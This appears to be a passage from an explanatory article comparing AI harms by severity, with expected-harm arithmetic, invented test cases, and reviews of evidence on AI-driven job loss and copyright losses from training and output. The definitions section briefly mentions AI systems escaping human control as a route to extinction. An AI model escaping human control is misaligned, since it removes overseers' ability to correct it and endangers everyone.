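# Comparing AI harms by severity: job loss, copyright erosion, surveillance, censorship and human extinction

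## What is being ranked, and how to state each harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work once thought to need a human mind, such as writing text, recognising faces or planning a task. Critics have blamed the use of these systems by companies and governments for very different harms, including lost jobs, weakened copyright, surveillance, censorship and possible human extinction. Nobody can give all five equal attention, so legislators, companies and voters rank them, sometimes openly in a table but more often through what they fund and ignore.

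Job loss here means that an employer uses AI for work it would otherwise have paid a person to do. Copyright gives authors, musicians and illustrators the right to decide who may copy their work and at what price. AI weakens that right when developers build a system by copying works without paying for them, or when the system produces cheap substitutes. Surveillance here means watching people with software that can identify faces or sift through messages on a scale that no police force has enough staff to match. Censorship means suppressing what people may say or read. A state can use AI to find and delete forbidden posts, or make a chatbot stay silent on certain subjects. Human extinction means the death of all people, which some researchers fear could result from AI systems that escape human control or from weapons that AI helps people build.

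These harms fall on different people. Job loss and copyright erosion hurt workers and creators in specific trades, and others often gain from their losses. Surveillance and censorship affect whole populations, but they affect dissidents far more than people with no criticism of the government. Extinction would kill everyone, including the people who built the AI system.

The harms are also measured in different units. The British Treasury's handbook for judging public projects, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), separates effects that analysts can express in money, effects they can express in numbers but not in money, and effects they can only describe in words. Lost wages and lost royalties belong mostly to the first group. Analysts can count the people affected by surveillance and censorship, but what each person has lost mostly has to be described in words. The obvious measure of extinction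 is the number of deaths, but people fiercely dispute whether that number covers the whole loss.

Four of the five harms already exist in some form. Employers have replaced some work with AI, developers have trained systems on works they did not license, police forces run face recognition, and some states require chatbot filters. These examples do not show how much harm has been done. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability.

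The harms also differ in irremediability, the extent to which the people affected cannot be restored to their earlier position. An employer or a court can repay lost income, at least in part. Switching off a city's cameras does not bring back a protest that people were too frightened to attend. After extinction, nobody is left to compensate. The commentary on the United Nations' principles for business, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, uses "scale, scope and irremediable character" to judge severity. UNGP Reporting's *Severe Human Rights Impact* defines scale as the gravity of the effect on the right and scope as the number of people it reaches or could reach, and treats any one of the three characteristics as enough to make an impact severe. A false match that puts an innocent man in prison for ten years can therefore count as severe even though it affects only one person.

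### Severity, likelihood, expected harm and priority

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, regardless of how likely it is. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risks, describes it as the magnitude or intensity of the negative impacts and gives each affected group its own severity value. Separate values seem right, since the same system can inconvenience one group and end another's livelihood. Likelihood is the probability that a stated harm happens within a stated period.

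Expected harm puts the two together. Multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results:

$$E = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $h_i$ is its size. Suppose a machine has a 9% chance of killing 100 people, a 1% chance of killing 10,000, and a 90% chance of killing nobody. Its expected harm is 9 + 100 = 109 deaths, even though it will most likely kill nobody. Most of the total comes from the rarest outcome. This is typical of such sums, and it makes them sensitive to small probabilities that nobody knows well.

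Priority is how much effort a harm should get, which depends on its severity, its likelihood and what effort can achieve. People confuse these four ideas, but ranking harms by each can give four different orders, as three made-up dangers to one region over ten years show.

| Danger | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood in ten years | Expected deaths | Expected deaths that $1 million would prevent |
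|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam failure | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 5 |
| Severe flood | 100 | 50% | 50 | 1 |
| Bad road junction | 20 | 100% | 20 | 18 |

The dam ranks first by severity and last by likelihood, while the flood ranks first by expected harm. If the harms are ranked by how much the next million dollars could reduce them, the junction comes first, because traffic lights are cheap and effective. The dam comes second and the flood last, since a million dollars of flood wall achieves almost nothing. So someone who thinks extinction is worse than job loss and someone who would rather spend this year's money on retraining workers may not disagree about anything.

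The law also mixes these ideas. The European Union's AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, but the definition doesn't say how to combine them. The obvious method, multiplication, requires numbers, and the Act also applies the word to fundamental rights, which lawyers weigh in words. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* treats this as a problem for anyone who has to apply the Act. Human rights practice mostly avoids the problem by giving severity the most weight and using probability, where it helps, to decide which impact to deal with first.

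### A bare name has no rank

"Job loss" can mean that a studio lets two copywriters go and both soon find similar work, or that no employer anywhere has any reason to pay a human for anything. The other terms cover almost as wide a range. Surveillance runs from a camera in a shop to a state that knows where everyone is at all times. Censorship runs from a chatbot that declines to joke about a president to a country where nobody can look up its history. Copyright erosion might mean one unpaid licence fee or the end of writing as a paid occupation.

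Each name, then, covers a range of severities. Two harms can be ranked by name alone only if the mildest version of one is worse than the worst version of the other. Extinction probably passes this test on severity, because it has no mild version. The other four overlap with each other: total surveillance is worse than a dozen layoffs, but mass permanent unemployment is worse than a shop camera. Much of the disagreement over AI harms comes from comparing the worst version of one with the everyday version of another, so that the choice of versions determines which harm ranks higher.

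"Human extinction" is a better term for this ranking than "existential catastrophe", which writers on the subject often use. Existential catastrophe means extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, such as unending tyranny. Such a tyranny would presumably rest on surveillance and censorship, so the broader term would include the worst forms of two harms it is being compared with.

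### What to fix before ranking

An early European Parliament draft of the AI Act, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined "significant risk" by severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by whether the risk could affect one individual, many people or a particular group. These criteria cover most of what a statement of harm needs, but a ranking also needs a baseline, a rule for losses that are someone else's gains, and a way to avoid counting the same loss twice.

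Degree is the amount that each affected person loses. An average is often enough, but it hides how much losses vary from person to person. If a million people lose $100,000 each, the total is $100 billion, the same as if a hundred thousand people lose $1 million each. Many people would call the second case worse, or at least different, so a statement of harm should give the loss per person and the number of people affected separately.

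A comparison of harms also has to settle whose losses count. *The Green Book 2026* sets the scope of an appraisal as UK society, meaning all residents of the United Kingdom, and leaves out visitors and potential residents. This is reasonable for a road scheme. Applied to AI, it would exclude an illustrator in Brazil whose drawings went into a British company's image generator, and it would count a catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth only as the deaths of UK residents, who are under one per cent of humanity. Whether to also count people who would have been born later is a separate dispute, and it matters enormously for extinction.

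Period means two things, and it is easy to state only one. The first is the window in which the harm may begin. A probability has no meaning without this window. A 1% chance over twenty years is about one in 2,000 each year, if the yearly chance is constant, whereas a 1% chance every year adds up to about 18% over the same twenty years. The second is how long the effects last and how much of that time the analyst counts. *The Green Book 2026* sets ten years for regulations and sixty for infrastructure such as roads and railways. If a worker loses her trade at thirty, the ten-year rule leaves most of her lost career out of the total. Short periods make harms that are slow or have not started look less severe, and a ranking over five years may well reverse over fifty.

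#### The baseline

The baseline for measuring a harm is what would have happened without the AI system, which may differ from what happened in the past. If an industry was losing 10,000 jobs a year and would have kept doing so, but AI has raised the losses to 12,000, then AI accounts for 2,000 of them. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses the same approach in its guidance on economic analysis, where the effect of a rule is the difference between the economy with the rule and the economy without it (EPA, 2024).

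Philosophers have an exact version of this, the counterfactual comparative account, on which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) turns the account into a number for an AI system's choices: the expected gain in utility had the system taken a default decision instead. That number never falls below zero, so a decision that leaves someone better off counts as no harm rather than as negative harm. For person $i$, writing $W_i$ for how well her life goes, one can put the idea like this:

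$$\text{harm}_i = \max\left(0,\; W_i^{\text{baseline}} - W_i^{\text{AI}}\right)$$

The difficulty in applying the formula is all in its first term. One member of the expert panel that Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked whether harm meant something absolute or a contrast with a world without AI. Defining harm as a contrast still leaves open what to compare against. If a state filters its citizens' chatbots, they have lost something compared with having unfiltered chatbots, but they may have gained compared with having none, since a censored assistant still helps with tax forms and algebra. We can choose the baseline by asking which decision is being judged. If it is the decision to filter, the baseline is the same country with the same chatbots and no filter.

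Copyright has the same ambiguity. Creators have lost licence fees if the alternative is a world where developers paid for every work they used. If the alternative is a world where nobody built the systems, creators have lost no licence fees, but they now have to compete with machine-made pictures.

The baseline is also a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Mercatus, an American centre that publishes on regulation, advises agencies to admit this and, where necessary, to set out several baselines and compare every option with each. People who rank AI harms should follow this advice more often. They usually leave the baseline unstated, and two people with different baselines in mind can argue for a long time.

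#### Transfers and losses

A transfer is a loss to one party that is an equal gain to another, so it does not by itself make society richer or poorer. *The Green Book 2026* gives taxes, grants, fines and social security payments as typical examples, and treats redundancy pay the same way. Transfers matter when the formula above is summed over everyone. Adding up $\text{harm}_i$ gives the gross loss, the total lost by those who lose. Adding up $W_i^{\text{baseline}} - W_i^{\text{AI}}$ instead, with gains left in as negative numbers, gives the net loss. If $W$ is in dollars and AI only moves $1 billion from illustrators to software companies, the gross loss is $1 billion and the net loss is zero.

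Economists tend to prefer ranking harms by the net figure. This is reasonable, since a society that called every shift of income a harm would have to count every successful new business as one. But a net figure of zero can hide large losses to some people. Equitable Growth (2023), an American research group, objected to a 2019 proposal to restrict food aid that counted billions of dollars of cuts only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government. The cuts would have caused real and often cascading harm to the people who lost the aid. The group also supported giving a dollar more weight when it belongs to a poor household than to a rich one. With such weights, a transfer from poor to rich lowers total welfare even though the dollars balance.

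The Treasury's rule partly meets this objection. Officials may let transfers cancel out in the main sum or leave them out of it, but either way the analysis of who wins and who loses has to show them. The choice of method matters when people rank by ratios. A project with benefits of 30 and costs of 10 has a ratio of 3. Adding a transfer of 100 to both sides lowers the ratio to 130 to 110, about 1.2, but the net gain is still 20. For AI harms, it is safer to give both the gross and net loss and say which one determines the ranking.

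The distinction matters much more for some harms than for others. Much of what workers and creators lose may go to other people as lower prices or higher profits. Surveillance gives the watcher some benefit, perhaps fewer burglaries, but that benefit need not equal what the people being watched lose. When a person dies, nobody else gains the years of life that person loses.

#### Counting a loss once

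Harms cause other harms, and counting both a cause and its effect inflates the total. Prospect, a British magazine, gives a well-known example from transport. A new railway makes journeys faster, which raises the value of land near the station. The planner may count the time saved or the higher land value as a benefit, but not both.

AI harms are also easy to count twice. If an illustrator loses a client to an image generator trained on her drawings, an analyst could list her loss under both job loss and copyright. If people stop going to meetings because they know cameras follow them, the analyst could count that under both surveillance and censorship. It does not matter much which heading a loss goes under, as long as it is counted only once. A separate note can still record that one harm contributes to another, because that affects where to intervene.

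### Five invented test cases

The five cases below are invented, because ranking methods are hard to judge in the abstract and the facts about real AI harms are so disputed that a bad method can go unnoticed. The numbers are round and fixed, and none is an estimate or a forecast.

| Case | What happens | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Job loss | AI displaces one million workers, and each loses $100,000 in lifetime earnings | Certain | $100 billion |
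| 2. Copyright | 500,000 creators each lose $5,000 a year for five years | Certain | $12.5 billion |
| 3. Surveillance | A city of 10 million people lives under constant face recognition for five years | Certain | 50 million person-years under watch |
| 4. Censorship | A state filters the chatbots that 100 million people use, for five years | Certain | 500 million person-years of filtered use |
| 5. Extinction | All 8.2 billion people die | 1% within twenty years | 8.2 billion deaths if it happens; 82 million expected deaths |

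A person-year is one person living under the condition for one year. Each case is compared with the same world without that use of AI. The baseline for case 4 is therefore the same chatbots with no filter, and the 1% in case 5 is risk that AI adds. No loss in one case is an effect of another. The dollar totals are gross. The cases don't specify how much of that money goes to employers, developers or customers, or what the city in case 3 does with its recordings.

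The first four cases are certain, so their expected harm equals their severity, and likelihood is a difficulty only in the fifth. Case 1 is a larger gross financial loss than case 2 because it affects twice as many people and costs each of them four times as much. Cases 3 and 4 are harder to rank. The filter reaches ten times as many people as the cameras, but being watched on every street may be more than ten times as bad as having a chatbot that won't discuss the government, and we can't determine that from the table or the formula. Cases 3 and 4 also share no unit with cases 1 and 2, which are measured in dollars.

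The comparison has five steps, taken in order. The first is to state each harm by fixing the choices above, as the table does. The second is to use evidence to estimate how large and how likely the actual harm is. The third is to put the harms on a common scale, such as severity levels, money or years of life, leaving pairs unranked where no fair scale exists. The fourth is to check the ranking by changing the assumptions one at a time, seeing which positions move, and comparing the result with how other people rank the same harms. Deciding what to do comes last because it also depends on what a given effort would achieve, which a severity ranking doesn't show.

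## How bad is job loss from AI?

Case 1 supposes that a million displaced workers lose $100,000 each. Economists have decades of evidence on how much a displaced worker loses, though nearly all of it predates today's AI. Evidence on how many workers AI displaces began to accumulate only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the researchers producing it disagree.

### What one displaced worker loses

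In this research, a displaced worker is someone who loses an established job because the employer is shrinking. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, followed such workers through US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Their main sample is men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and left during a mass layoff that cut its staff by at least 30%. They compared these men's earnings with those of similar men who kept their jobs, adjusting for age, earlier pay and fixed differences between individuals.

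Against that baseline, men who lost their jobs while the economy was growing were down 25% of their former earnings in the first year. In recessions the figure was 39%. Most job losers do find work again, but at lower wages or with fewer hours, and the gap closes slowly. Ten to twenty years on it was still about 10% for those who lost jobs in good times and 15 to 20% for the others. To get a single figure, Davis and von Wachter added up the losses over twenty years:

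$$L = \sum_{s=1}^{20} \frac{d_s}{(1+r)^{s-1}}$$

Here $d_s$ is the pay lost in year $s$, and $r$ is a discount rate of 5%, which makes later losses count for less. They assumed the gap keeps shrinking at a steady rate after year ten. The table gives their results, with a rough conversion to today's money that assumes US consumer prices have risen about 90% since 2000.

| Who lost the job | Loss, 2000 dollars | Loss, today's dollars | Loss in years of former pay | The same, in recessions |
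|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men up to 50 | $77,557 | $147,000 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Men 21–30 | $50,240 | $95,000 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Men 31–40 | $49,599 | $94,000 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Men 41–50 (over 15 years) | $98,519 | $187,000 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Women 21–50 | $38,033 | $72,000 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

An earlier analysis of the same records found very similar losses when it compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms. This suggests that the losses don't arise mainly because firms lay off their weakest workers first, who would have earned less anyway. Adding people who quit or who left in smaller layoffs to the comparison group makes more difference, lowering the estimated loss by about a quarter.

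The $100,000 figure in case 1 is fair for an established worker. A loss of 1.7 years of pay comes to about that much for someone earning $58,000 a year. The figure is too low for a man in his late forties with a good salary, especially in a recession, and far too high for someone who had been in the job for six months and finds another within weeks. Davis and von Wachter warn that many layoffs, perhaps most, involve little financial loss, so the million workers in case 1 have to be people who lost settled jobs. The $100,000 covers only their lost pay, and a full lifetime total would be somewhat higher, because Davis and von Wachter's estimate stops after twenty years and discounts heavily.

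#### Health and well-being

Losing a job can shorten workers' lives as well as cut their pay. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the employment records of Pennsylvanian workers from the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, death rates in the year after displacement were 50 to 100% higher than expected. The effect shrank quickly, but twenty years later the yearly risk of death was still 10 to 15% higher. Few people die in middle age, so even at double the usual death rate nearly all of these men survived the year, but the extra risk adds up over a lifetime. An earlier version of the paper, *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, estimated that a man displaced at 40 would lose about 1.5 years of life if the extra risk never went away.

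These mortality effects come from Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, which was a very bad place to lose a job. Davis and von Wachter call them a very bad case and expect smaller effects in most other times and places. If a third of the effect applied to case 1, a million displaced workers would together lose half a million years of life, which the $100 billion total does not include. The same review cites evidence that the children of people who lose their jobs do worse at school.

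Unemployment also makes people less satisfied with their lives, and lost income explains only part of the drop. Researchers can isolate the effect of being out of work by comparing unemployed people with employed people on the same income. Economists have found a gap in satisfaction between these groups many times, and it is often larger than the effect of the lost income. The gap is hard to convert into dollars because extra income raises reported satisfaction only slightly. The sum that would make up for being out of work therefore comes out implausibly large, and it changes a lot with small changes in method.

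### When a whole occupation shrinks

In most of these studies, a firm or region was struggling while employers elsewhere still wanted the same skills. AI could shrink an occupation everywhere at once, so a translator whose agency replaced her with software couldn't simply move to another agency.

There are good reasons to expect larger losses in that situation. Davis and von Wachter report that displaced workers who went straight into a stable job in their old industry earned significantly more than the rest, and that losses tend to grow with the years someone has spent in an occupation. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* models why job loss costs workers so much, and treats those who switch occupation separately from those who stay because their earnings recover differently. The usual method of comparing displaced workers with those who kept their jobs could also miss part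 of the harm. If AI lowers the pay of translators who keep their jobs, displaced translators will seem to have lost less than they did.

Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) describes an early attempt by Goldman Sachs to compare workers displaced by AI with other displaced workers. The bank's economist Pierfrancesco Mei used US government survey data on more than 15,000 workers who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The survey doesn't record whether AI was the cause, so he scored each worker on how exposed the occupation was to AI, how far the industry had adopted it, and whether the employer had abolished the position. He treated the top 30% as probably displaced by AI. Since 2025, that group has taken about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a job, and its members were about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work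 a year later. He found no significant difference between the groups before 2023.

The score is a guess about causes. The comparison is with other people who lost their jobs, so the extra month comes on top of the usual cost of losing a job. It was about five weeks for workers aged 35 or over and three weeks for younger workers. Many of those affected, especially the older ones, moved into work that is at least as exposed to AI, so some of them may lose their jobs again.

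Timing could matter as much as occupation. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joseph Briggs, also of Goldman, found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, the recession column of the table gives the better estimate of the loss, which is about $145,000 for a man earning $58,000.

### How many workers

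The simplest way to count jobs lost to AI is to add up the cuts that employers attribute to it. Goldman counted 208,000 such cuts announced in the US between May 2023 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). This could be too high, since some announced cuts never take place and employers may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales to make themselves look better. It could also be too low, because it leaves out vacancies that employers decided not to fill.

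Most of AI's effect on jobs is probably in vacancies left unfilled. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a job market with little hiring and little firing, which Goldman expects to last another year. The most closely watched evidence on hiring is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees and sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

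Nearly all of the 19% gap comes from employers hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations have not been leaving or losing their jobs at a higher rate, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Some of the people who weren't hired will have found other work, and nobody has yet worked out how much not being hired harms each person.

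#### Is AI the cause?

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work is to blame for much of the fall in junior hiring, because beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and slower to learn, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced staff. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the jobs exposed to AI (the rank correlation is 0.77). The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Tested separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires, comparing occupations far apart on the exposure scale. When both are tested together, the remote-work effect persists, while the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

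The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT came out (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young*, 2026).

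Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this objection with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. In their data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and controlling for remote work only reduced this to 15. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the 18-point fall to 9. That result is harder to interpret, because AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that degrees provide. They also found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which remote work doesn't obviously explain. *You're (not) Hired (2026)*, a US Census Bureau working paper based on government records, supports the general pattern. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI.

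One team measures the number of young people in work, and the other measures the junior share of new hires. The payroll records also run further into 2026. Neither team can directly show cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI on work. AI most likely explains part of the gap, and that part may be growing, but the evidence doesn't support attributing all 19% to AI.

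#### The whole economy

Across all workers, the effect is small or invisible so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment. The Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). AI doesn't appear to explain the rise in graduate unemployment either. Young graduates are considerably more likely than other young people to work in occupations exposed to AI, but the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows unemployment rising for both groups over the past three years.

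A larger estimate, from research summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would have predicted. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap. The trend up to 2019 reflects neither, so it is a poor guide to how many jobs there would be without AI.

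Goldman's economists estimate that AI eliminates 25,000 jobs a month by replacing people and adds 9,000 by helping them, a net loss of 16,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). At the gross rate, the United States would reach case 1's million lost jobs in a little over three years. Goldman also expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, over a decade, which IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) distinguishes from permanent unemployment. If each of them lost $100,000, the total would be $1.5 trillion, fifteen times case 1, but many would lose much less because the $100,000 figure fits only established workers.

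### What offsets the loss, and for whom

AI also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that US construction employment connected with data centres has risen 319,000 above its trend since 2022. In an OECD survey described in People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026), employers that use AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting it. AI can also lower prices by making production cheaper. Unemployment insurance temporarily replaces part of the pay that workers lose, and a government can tax people who gain from AI to support those who are worse off.

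Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full, even if they never do. Suppose that the AI in case 1 saves $150 billion and that all of it reaches 300 million customers as lower prices. Each customer gains $500, and society is $50 billion better off after subtracting the $100 billion the workers lost. The customers could compensate the workers in full by giving up about $333 each, and would still be $167 ahead. Without that compensation, a displaced worker gets only the $500 she gains as a customer and is still down $99,500.

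In practice, compensation falls well short of what laid-off workers lose. Davis and von Wachter note that even Germany's generous unemployment benefits replace only a modest share of lost earnings. The new jobs mostly go to other people, because a data centre needs electricians and the laid-off worker may be a graphic designer. Money may not cover the whole loss either, since death rates rise among laid-off workers even in Sweden and Norway, where health care is universal and welfare is generous.

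In an essay reported by Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, an adviser to three US presidents, concludes that governments should aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments. He would spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The findings on health and life satisfaction support his view more strongly than the findings on pay. Most displaced workers already find new jobs and lose money mainly because those jobs pay less, so a guaranteed job at half the old wage would leave much of the harm in place.

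### Three degrees of job loss

Temporary displacement is the mildest form of job loss. Someone earning $60,000 a year who is out of work for three months and then finds a similar job loses $15,000, less any benefits. If AI makes the search a month longer, they lose another $5,000. This is unpleasant and sometimes frightening, but savings and insurance can cover most of the loss.

Losing an occupation long-term is much worse. No employer will pay for the worker's old skills, so she has to start again at a lower level. The displaced-worker studies suggest a loss of $100,000 to $150,000 for someone who had the same salary. Case 1 belongs in this category, and perhaps young people who never get into the occupation they trained for do too, though they have no former wage to measure a loss against. Lambert and Schindler cite research on lasting damage to people who start their careers in bad years.

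In an economy that needs little human labour, people who lost their jobs would not find new ones. Setting $d_s$ in the formula above to the entire wage for all twenty years gives a loss of 13.1 years of pay, or about $785,000 for the same worker. That is nearly eight times the average in Davis and von Wachter's sample, and almost everyone who works for a living would suffer this loss. None of the employment figures from 2026 show this happening. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, also quoted by IBTimes UK, expects net job losses of less than 2 to 4% over the next five years.

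That $785,000 is a gross loss. Machines would still produce the goods, probably more of them, so most of the lost wages would go to the machines' owners. If enough of that income were redistributed, people could be richer than they are now and free of jobs many of them dislike. Otherwise, most would have nothing to sell and would lose the political leverage of being able to strike. How bad this is therefore depends far more on who gets the income than it does for a layoff today. The evidence on life satisfaction helps little here because it comes from people who were out of work while most of their neighbours had jobs. Nobody knows how much of their unhappiness would remain if hardly anyone worked.

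## How bad is the loss of copyright protection?

In case 2, 500,000 creators keep their occupation but each earn $5,000 a year less for five years. Critics of AI often fail to distinguish three harms behind losses like this: unpaid copying to train models, competition from the models' output, and rulings or laws that could weaken creators' copyright for decades. A creator can suffer one of these harms without the others. A developer may copy a novelist's books without reducing their sales, and a poet whose work was never copied still has to compete with machine-written verse.

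### What copyright is for

Writing a book can take years, but copying it costs almost nothing. If anyone could sell copies, competition would push the price down towards the cost of printing, and the author might earn too little to write another. Copyright prevents this by letting authors control copying for a limited time, in many countries until 70 years after their death. In American law, copyright is meant to benefit the public. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) quotes the constitutional clause that lets Congress grant such rights to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts".

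Copyright covers the particular words, images or sounds an author chose. It does not cover facts or ideas, and generally does not cover style, so anyone may report the same news or paint in the same style.

American law also excuses some unlicensed copying as fair use, for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* lists the four factors judges weigh: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it does something different from the original. Nobody can be sure that a use is fair until a judge has weighed all four factors.

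The European Union has a more definite rule, the text-and-data-mining exception, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) lists two main conditions for this exception, that the copier has lawful access to the work and that the owner has not reserved the right to copy it for this purpose. In practice, European creators who don't want their works copied this way have to opt out.

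### Copying works to train a model

The best-known payment for this kind of copying came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case that authors brought against the developer of the Claude chatbot. Anthropic had downloaded pirated books to build a central library and trained its models on books from that library. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) reports that in 2025 Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", but that keeping pirated copies for the library was not fair use. He did not decide whether pirating a book purely for training would be lawful. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion.

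The settlement covers 482,460 books and pays about $3,000 for each, before fees and costs (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). An author and a publisher who both own rights in a book share the payment. The table compares the sum with other possible valuations of the same books. Statutory damages are amounts a court can award without proof of any loss.

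| Value per book | Total | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $9.6 million | An assumed shop price for one copy |
| $200 | $96 million | Lowest statutory damages |
| $750 | $362 million | Usual statutory minimum |
| About $3,100 | $1.5 billion | The settlement |
| $150,000 | $72 billion | Highest statutory damages |

A settlement is an amount that both sides prefer to going to trial. It depends on the damages a jury could award and the chance of losing, and only loosely on what the authors lost. Compared with a world where Anthropic bought one copy of each book, as it did for some books, the authors and publishers lost less than 1% of what they are getting. They lost more compared with a world where Anthropic also paid for permission to train, but the settlement amount doesn't reflect the value of that permission because the judge had already ruled that the training was lawful.

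The $1.5 billion is also incomplete. It covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, which leaves out many self-published and foreign authors. The owners of the covered books gave up their claims over past copying, but kept any claims over Claude's output and anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

A licence fee would be a better measure of the loss, and a market for licences now exists. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers that license to AI companies, told Digiday (*Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*) that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and others have signed deals with publishers. A newspaper without a deal can point to these and claim the same price. But this argument is somewhat circular. Developers pay partly because they fear courts will require it, so the fee creators have "lost" depends on the legal question it is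 supposed to help answer.

### Competition from AI output

The most prominent forecast of creators' losses was commissioned by CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect creators' royalties, and produced by the consultancy PMP Strategy. It estimates that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue is at risk by 2028. The projected cumulative loss over five years is €22 billion, including €10 billion in music, according to GEMA's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI*.

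The forecast is based on "an unchanged regulatory framework", as PRS for Music's *CISAC AI study* notes, so it describes what happens if governments do nothing. The baseline in PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) is a world without generative AI, so the €22 billion is an estimate of creators' losses from generative AI, not from weak copyright alone. If developers paid for every song they trained on, a composer of background music for adverts would receive a fee but could still lose advertising work to AI.

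The forecast comes from an interested party, as does a similar one for members of the German and French collecting societies. GEMA reports the second forecast as 27% of revenue at risk and €2.7 billion lost by 2028. Either forecast could still be right, but "at risk" is looser than "lost", and readers often treat them as the same.

By late 2026, two years into the CISAC forecast, much of the evidence on actual losses came from lawsuits. At a hearing in October, lawyers for Universal and other music publishers told Judge Eumi Lee that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for "synthetic" lyrics in six months. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the publishers could not name a specific instance of market harm, and that Universal had called AI "overwhelmingly a net positive" for the industry (The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*). Neither argument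 is strong, because most people who ask a chatbot for a birthday song would never have hired a songwriter, and a record company can gain from AI while songwriters lose.

The evidence of substitution is stronger for news. Digiday reports that in filings unsealed in the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the head of ChatGPT called its products "largely substitutive, period". Microsoft found that users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to the Times and the Daily News 83 to 93% less often than users of its search engine. These are rates per use, so the damage to a newspaper depends on how many readers switch. If a tenth of its search visitors moved to a chatbot like Copilot, the newspaper would lose 8 or 9% of its search traffic.

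Little of this seems to involve word-for-word copying. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The count comes from a defendant, but even if it is ten times too low, readers are mostly leaving for summaries and paraphrases. Some of those only restate facts, which copyright never protected, so a newspaper can lose its audience to them without losing any legal right.

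#### Market dilution

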